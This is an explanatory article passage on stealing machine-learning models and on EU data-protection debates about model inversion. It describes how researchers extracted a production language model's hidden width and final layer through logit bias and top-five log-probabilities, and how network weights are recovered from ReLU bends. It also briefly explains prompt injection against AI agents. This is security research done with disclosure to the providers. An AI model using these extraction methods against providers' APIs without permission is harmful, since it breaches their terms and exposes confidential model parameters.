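Later research separated model stealing attacks by the attacker's goal. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguished accuracy, which means doing the task well, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original model, including its mistakes. An attacker who wants a free product needs accuracy, while one preparing another attack needs fidelity.

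An attacker can make an accurate copy of a model with few queries. The researchers gave an attacker 73,257 unlabelled photographs of house numbers and let the attacker query the target model on 250 of them. The attacker also learned from the rest of the photographs, and the resulting copy was 95.8% accurate, against 97.4% for the target. But these were the same photographs the target was trained on. In a harder test against a model trained on a billion Instagram images, about 130,000 queries improved the attacker's model only slightly, from 85.1% to 86.2% on a measure where the target scored 97.2%.

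An attacker who trains a copy can achieve only limited fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier with the target's own data and settings, but the copies agreed with the target on only about 93% of test pictures. Training involves random choices, and even when the researchers fixed those, tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic led to different models.

To get past this limit, an attacker has to calculate the weights directly, as in the 2016 attack on logistic regression. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line, the network's output also follows a straight line, except that it bends when a unit switches on or off. The size of the bend, measured in different directions, reveals that unit's weights. Carlini,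 Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these bends to recover a network's first layer, then removed that layer's effect and recovered the next. In less than an hour, using about three million queries, they copied a network of 100,000 parameters so closely that the outputs never differed by more than about 0.00000003.

They credit the 2016 paper with the first study of accuracy-based stealing and with exact copying of fully linear models, though Jagielski and colleagues list Lowd and Meek's attack as an earlier case of exact copying. The comparison with code-breaking was their own. A network's weights resemble a secret key, which the attacker tries to work out from chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. Their attack works only if the attacker knows the network's architecture and can see very precise numerical outputs.

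Cryptographers have since tried to extract models using only their predicted labels. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single unit that almost never switches off can block the attack, and that finding an input where it switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made label-only attacks several orders of magnitude faster, but demonstrated this on small networks.

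### The final layer of a language model

These methods do not work on large language models. A language model's input is words, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount, and the model contains many components besides ReLUs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, started from the output end instead and recovered the final layer.

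A language model gives a score, called a logit, to each of the l tokens in its vocabulary, which may number 100,000. It first condenses the prompt into a much shorter list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width, usually a few thousand. The final layer is a table of weights W, with l rows and h columns, that turns the short list g into scores:

scores = W × g.

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns. For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 2 might have a final layer that always makes the third score the sum of the first two. The service returns three numbers, but only two can vary freely, so every answer lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. Likewise, a real model's scores lie in a space with at most h dimensions, however large the vocabulary.

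The attacker sends many random prompts and checks whether each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists stops growing at h, which reveals the width. Because computers round numbers, the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the lists' singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also recovers the final layer, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

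No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score, for example to discourage a particular word. The attackers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and subtracted the bias. They repeated this across the vocabulary to get the full list of scores.

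OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggestions included stopping customers from using the bias and seeing log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive but does not prevent it. An attacker who sees no probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score.

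The stolen layer was a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. But the model's width gives some indication of its total size, which companies had kept secret, and nobody had previously extracted any exact parameters from a deployed language model of this kind. Carlini and colleagues trace the field's question to the 2016 work. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same leak at the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they viewed it more favorably because customers could use it to check whether a provider had quietly changed a model, and they thought that such benefits outweighed the harm to providers.

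*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top few scores, the kind real APIs return, still carry information about an input beyond what the user's question asked for.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on another, usually stronger model's answers. The new model has its own parameters and may have a different design, so distillation doesn't reveal the original's exact parameters or design. Researchers were already using distillation to compress large networks before 2016. Tramèr and colleagues cite that work, and their retraining attacks use much the same procedure against the owner's wishes.

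In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks. One operation by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's summary of a news report, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

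The US government made similar accusations that month. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that DeepSeek used this material to train its V3 and R1 models, and they describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

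It is debatable whether this amounts to theft. Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic and the agencies object to the false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breach of the terms of use. The case for misconduct is strong, but the case for theft in the ordinary sense is weaker, because the provider's own service returned every answer and the provider still has its model. Tramèr and colleagues put the word "steal" in quotation marks when they defined their attack in 2016. The figures come from a competitor of the accused companies and from that competitor's government, and they count exchanges without showing how much of a rival model's ability came from them.

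Distillation is also hard to prevent by redesigning an API, because it uses the answers that the API exists to provide. Providers can withhold some of a model's output, such as its intermediate reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from several commercial models. Blocking accounts does not help when the company doing the distilling buys other customers' conversations from a third party.

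In the University of Toronto's announcement of the 2016 paper's award, Ristenpart says that the paper anticipated problems that large AI companies now face, including how to design chat interfaces, and that making interfaces more resistant remains an open challenge. He describes the threat as the recovery of confidential parameters from systems like Claude and ChatGPT. Known attacks on such systems have recovered parameters only from the final layer. His point holds better for the general conflict that the paper identified between selling a model's answers and keeping other people from learning too much from them.

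### Tramèr's later career

Tramèr was a research assistant at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, when the 2016 paper appeared, and was about to start a doctorate at Stanford, according to MLconf. He studied there under the cryptographer Dan Boneh, spent a year at Google Brain, and is now an assistant professor at ETH Zurich. His group, the SPY Lab, designs attacks that test how badly systems can fail, in order to make them safer.

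In the 2016 paper, Tramèr, Ristenpart and their colleagues already followed this pattern. They attacked real services, informed the owners, and then tested whether the obvious defences would survive an attacker who adapted to them. Tramèr's 2025 papers include *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* and *The Attacker Moves Second*, which uses adaptive attacks to defeat defences for language models. His work on memorised training data addresses the other concern of the Ristenpart papers, which is what a model reveals about the people in its data.

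More of his recent work concerns AI agents, which read web pages and messages and act on them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material so that the agent carries them out. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*, he co-founded the company Invariant Labs and will design guardrails against these attacks in a project that Schmidt Sciences funds. ELLIS's *Publications* lists a 2026 paper on protecting web agents from untrusted content, which he wrote with five others, including Matthew Jagielski, the lead author of the 2019 study of accuracy and fidelity.

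## Model inversion in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company that trains a model on customer records needs a legal ground to use them, such as consent. Lawyers have usually treated the finished model as the company's intellectual property, outside the GDPR until someone applies it to a person. Companies can therefore sell or rent out a model much more freely than the data it was trained on.

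Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, used the attacks of Fredrikson and colleagues to argue that some models may be personal data. People's rights of access, erasure and objection would then apply to the model.

With a right of access, people could ask where a model came from and who had received it. They probably could not demand a copy, because it might expose everyone else in the training data. A company that obtains personal data from elsewhere must normally tell the people concerned where it got the data. If contacting them would take disproportionate effort, it may have to publish that information instead, so buyers of such models might have to disclose their origin.

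To erase someone from a model, a company would have to retrain it without that person's record, which is expensive, or alter the trained model, and few methods for doing that existed in 2018. Removing one record rarely changes what a model has learned, so Veale and colleagues expected the right to erasure to be more useful to groups acting together.

The right to object is harder to apply. Querying a model is more like consulting a whole data set than looking up one record, so one person's objection might stop all use of the model. Veale and colleagues considered this a possible reading of the law, though probably a disproportionate one.

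Companies would also have new duties. If a company passed on a model without a legal ground and someone inverted it, the company would probably have committed a data breach. Veale and colleagues found this "relatively shocking", because trading models can protect people from having their raw data traded.

### From a leaky model to personal data

The argument begins with pseudonymised data, such as patient records in which a hospital has replaced names with codes and stored the list of names separately. Nobody can tell from the coded records alone whom they describe, but the list can restore the names, so the GDPR's rules on personal data still apply.

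Veale and colleagues compare the coded records to a model, and the list to a second data set about some of the same people. In the 2015 survey experiment, for example, the decision tree contained no names, but someone who knew a respondent's other answers could use it to infer whether that person had admitted to infidelity. By their argument, if one company holds both the tree and those answers, the tree is personal data too.

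One organisation will often hold the model and another the second data set. Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, covers this situation by requiring an assessment of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the company or another person to identify someone, given the cost, time and available technology.

The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016), a case about the changing IP addresses that internet providers assign to their customers. A website operator sees only the address, while the provider knows the customer's name. The court held that the address can be personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means of obtaining the name. Veale and colleagues conclude that a model can be personal data even if someone else holds the data needed to invert it.

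For membership inference, they rely on *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's exam answers. The court held that "any information" need not be sensitive or private. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Membership of a training set would therefore qualify as personal data, even if it is trivial.

Critics of the court's approach fear that it makes almost everything personal data. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova gives the example of weather readings that a smart city feeds into a system for profiling residents' behaviour. Veale and colleagues say their argument doesn't need such a broad definition, because an inverted model yields information about particular people.

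Of the experiments, the survey attack best supports this argument, because it was far more precise for people whose answers were used to train the tree. The warfarin attack supports it poorly. Veale and colleagues' definition of model inversion requires the attacker to learn more about people in the training data than about others, and in the warfarin study that difference was small. They acknowledge McSherry's objection to the study only in a footnote.

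They also cite the finding that skilled workers could usually match a reconstructed face to the right person in a line-up, but wrongly attribute it to a black-box attack. It came from a white-box attack on the simplest network, and the black-box version was far slower on deeper ones. The difference matters under Recital 26 because a very slow attack may not be a means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

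Veale and colleagues set model stealing aside because, without a further breach of confidentiality, it threatens intellectual property rather than privacy. But stealing a model can make such a breach much easier, as Tramèr and colleagues showed when they reconstructed faces from a stolen copy. A regulator assessing how easily someone could invert a model therefore also has to consider how easily they could copy it.

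Veale and colleagues had doubts about their own conclusion. They knew of no documented attacks outside research, and they found it "disconnected and arbitrary" for people's rights to depend on a security flaw. A person may have good reason to object to a model that profiles them even if nobody can invert it. Leaks are also hard to prove, because neither the person complaining nor the regulator is likely to hold the second data set. They presented the idea as a regulatory experiment, "potentially realistic" but "far from advisable" as a foundation for governing algorithms.

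### Who makes the identification?

Leiser and Dechesne, in *Governing machine learning models*, replied that even a model open to these attacks is not personal data. A model holds numerical correlations, which they regard as anonymous, whereas a database holds records that its owner can find, correct and delete. They compare a model to the formula for body mass index, which lets people estimate someone's weight from their height but contains nobody's data.

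They also dispute the face experiment, arguing that the model is only a tool for producing a picture and that the worker at the line-up identifies the person. In their view, the picture becomes personal data through that worker's judgement and other outside information.

This misses how the attack works. The attacker starts with a name and uses the model to produce a matching face, so the picture is linked to a person before any worker sees it. The line-up only measured how good the likeness was. The GDPR also does not require the data to identify anyone on its own, since its definition includes people who can be identified indirectly. The comparison with body mass index is stronger, but it applies mainly to cases like warfarin, where the model captures a general pattern. It does not explain why the survey attack worked so much better on the people whose answers were used to train the tree.

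Leiser and Dechesne base a better legal argument on *Breyer*. The court said in that case that a person is not identifiable if identifying them is illegal, or takes so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant. Leiser and Dechesne argue that inversion and membership attacks are crimes, citing British laws against computer misuse and against re-identifying people in de-identified data, and so are not means reasonably likely to be used. They also think it absurd that a company holding anonymous data should acquire the duties of a data controller because a criminal attacked it, and argue that the attacker should bear those duties instead.

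But these attacks often require no break-in. BigML's users had published their decision trees, along with the counts that made the survey attack precise, and a paying customer can attack a prediction service by sending it ordinary queries. Leiser and Dechesne accept that membership inference need not breach any protection. The re-identification offence covers only "de-identified personal data", so if a model contains only anonymous information, as they maintain, it is hard to see how the offence could cover inverting it.

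On a practical level, they worry that the GDPR becomes unmanageable if it covers too much. They would rather rely on criminal law, the duty to keep personal data secure, and trade secret law, which encourages companies to guard their models. These laws can deter attackers, but they give people whose data was used in training no right to find out where a model has gone.

### Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board

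Regulators have also disagreed. In October 2023 the Danish data protection authority compared an AI model to a statistical report and concluded that the model as such contains no personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection reached the same conclusion about language models in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection bases this argument on how the models process text. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and converts them to numbers. During training it learns, for example, that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (as in "Mühe", German for "effort"). The Commissioner regards this as knowledge about language rather than about Mia Müller. Unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, the fragments and the learned relationships between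 them don't point to a particular person or that person's property. On this view the stored information doesn't relate to anyone, so it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify a person.

However, models can put the fragments back together, as GPT-2 did with private individuals' contact details. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection accepts that models sometimes reproduce training data, but argues that plausible personal details may be coincidental and that checking them requires the training data. Extraction also takes expertise, and German law may forbid it. Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT, but the paper points out that this figure excludes the researchers' time and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

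These points show that large-scale extraction was laborious in 2024. They are less convincing when applied to a single person, who can recognise their own phone number without seeing the training data.

Under the Hamburg position, people could exercise their rights over what they type into a chatbot and what it returns, but not over the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully. Even so, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection advises companies to install filters and other protections against extraction.

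In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so regulators must examine each one.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model or that queries will produce it, intentionally or not. The EDPB takes the word "insignificant" from *Breyer*. Regulators must consider all the means reasonably likely to be used, as in Recital 26. Models designed to provide personal data, such as one tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, automatically fail the test.

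The EDPB also differs from Hamburg on encoding. It holds that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its technical form hides the connection. The legality of an attack matters less to the EDPB than to Leiser and Dechesne. Regulators take legal safeguards and limits on access into account, but they must also consider unintended third parties who might obtain the model. A public model may therefore need stronger protection than one that only a company's employees can use.

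Because the test applies to every person in the training data, an attack can matter even if it rarely succeeds. The survey attack missed most of its targets, but a decision tree that exposes even a few people would be hard to call anonymous. The warfarin model is a less clear case, because the attack hardly singled out the people in its training data.

Companies have to support any claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB tells regulators to look at how a company chose and filtered its data, whether it limited overfitting or used differential privacy, and how it tested the model against attacks, including model inversion. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attack tested. If the documentation does not show effective protection, the regulator may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This partly answers Veale and colleagues' worry about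 proof, since the people whose data is in the model no longer have to prove the leak themselves.

The result also affects models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another company should make an appropriate check on how the developer obtained the data before using the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB agrees with Hamburg that the developer's violation should not make later use of the model unlawful.

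Ristenpart's work reached this opinion both directly and through legal scholarship. The Irish request cited Veale and colleagues on model inversion. The EDPB's footnote on training-data extraction research lists the 2015 inversion paper alongside Veale and colleagues, the GPT-2 study and *The Secret Revealer*. The legal test comes from the GDPR and the EU court. The security papers helped show that the risk was real, but by 2024 they were a small part of the evidence.

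### Different meanings of "model inversion"

The lawyers and regulators in this debate use the same term for different things.

| Source | What "model inversion" means |
|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | Inferring a person's unknown attribute, whether or not that person was in the training data, or reconstructing a typical input such as a face |
| Veale and colleagues | Recovering some of the training data about people who also appear in a second data set |
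| Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection | Drawing conclusions about statistical properties of the training data, without extracting records |
| EDPB | An attack to test for, listed separately from attribute inference, regurgitation and reconstruction |

Veale and colleagues narrowed the term to people in the training data, which suits a legal argument about whether the model contains their data. The Hamburg definition appears in a footnote that separates model inversion and membership inference from extraction, and according to which neither of the first two shows that a model stores anything. This description better fits research that Veale and colleagues mention as a forerunner, in which attackers tried to find out whether a company had trained its speech recognition system on certain accents. It does not fit the survey attack, which revealed particular respondents' answers.

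The EDPB's usage is closer to that of the security papers, since it cites the 2015 attack as research on extraction. But "attribute inference", which it lists as a separate attack, better describes Fredrikson and colleagues' 2014 work on warfarin. A company that reports passing a test against "model inversion" should therefore specify which attack it tried.

### The dispute over the definition since 2025

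In September 2025 the EU court decided *EDPS v SRB*, a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its agency for failing banks. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the court affirmed that pseudonymised data can be personal data in some circumstances. Veale and colleagues had assumed that it always is. If the status of pseudonymised data depends on who can realistically get the key to re-identify people, the same model might be personal data for a company that has a matching data set but not for a company that doesn't.

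The European Commission cited this judgment when it proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law dated 19 November 2025. According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have been personal under the proposed definition. A company holding a model but no matching data set would have had a stronger case that the GDPR did not cover the model.

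The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion of 11 February 2026. The supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Nine days later, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, omitted the change.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), included a provision on passing pseudonymised data to someone who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people. If a leaky model is like pseudonymised data, such a rule could affect the sale of models. The Council's position also covers the use of sensitive data to train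 AI, which happens before a finished model exists.

Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition of personal data, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports that the Parliament paused its talks after a split within its largest group, the EPP. For now, regulators must keep applying the existing definition.
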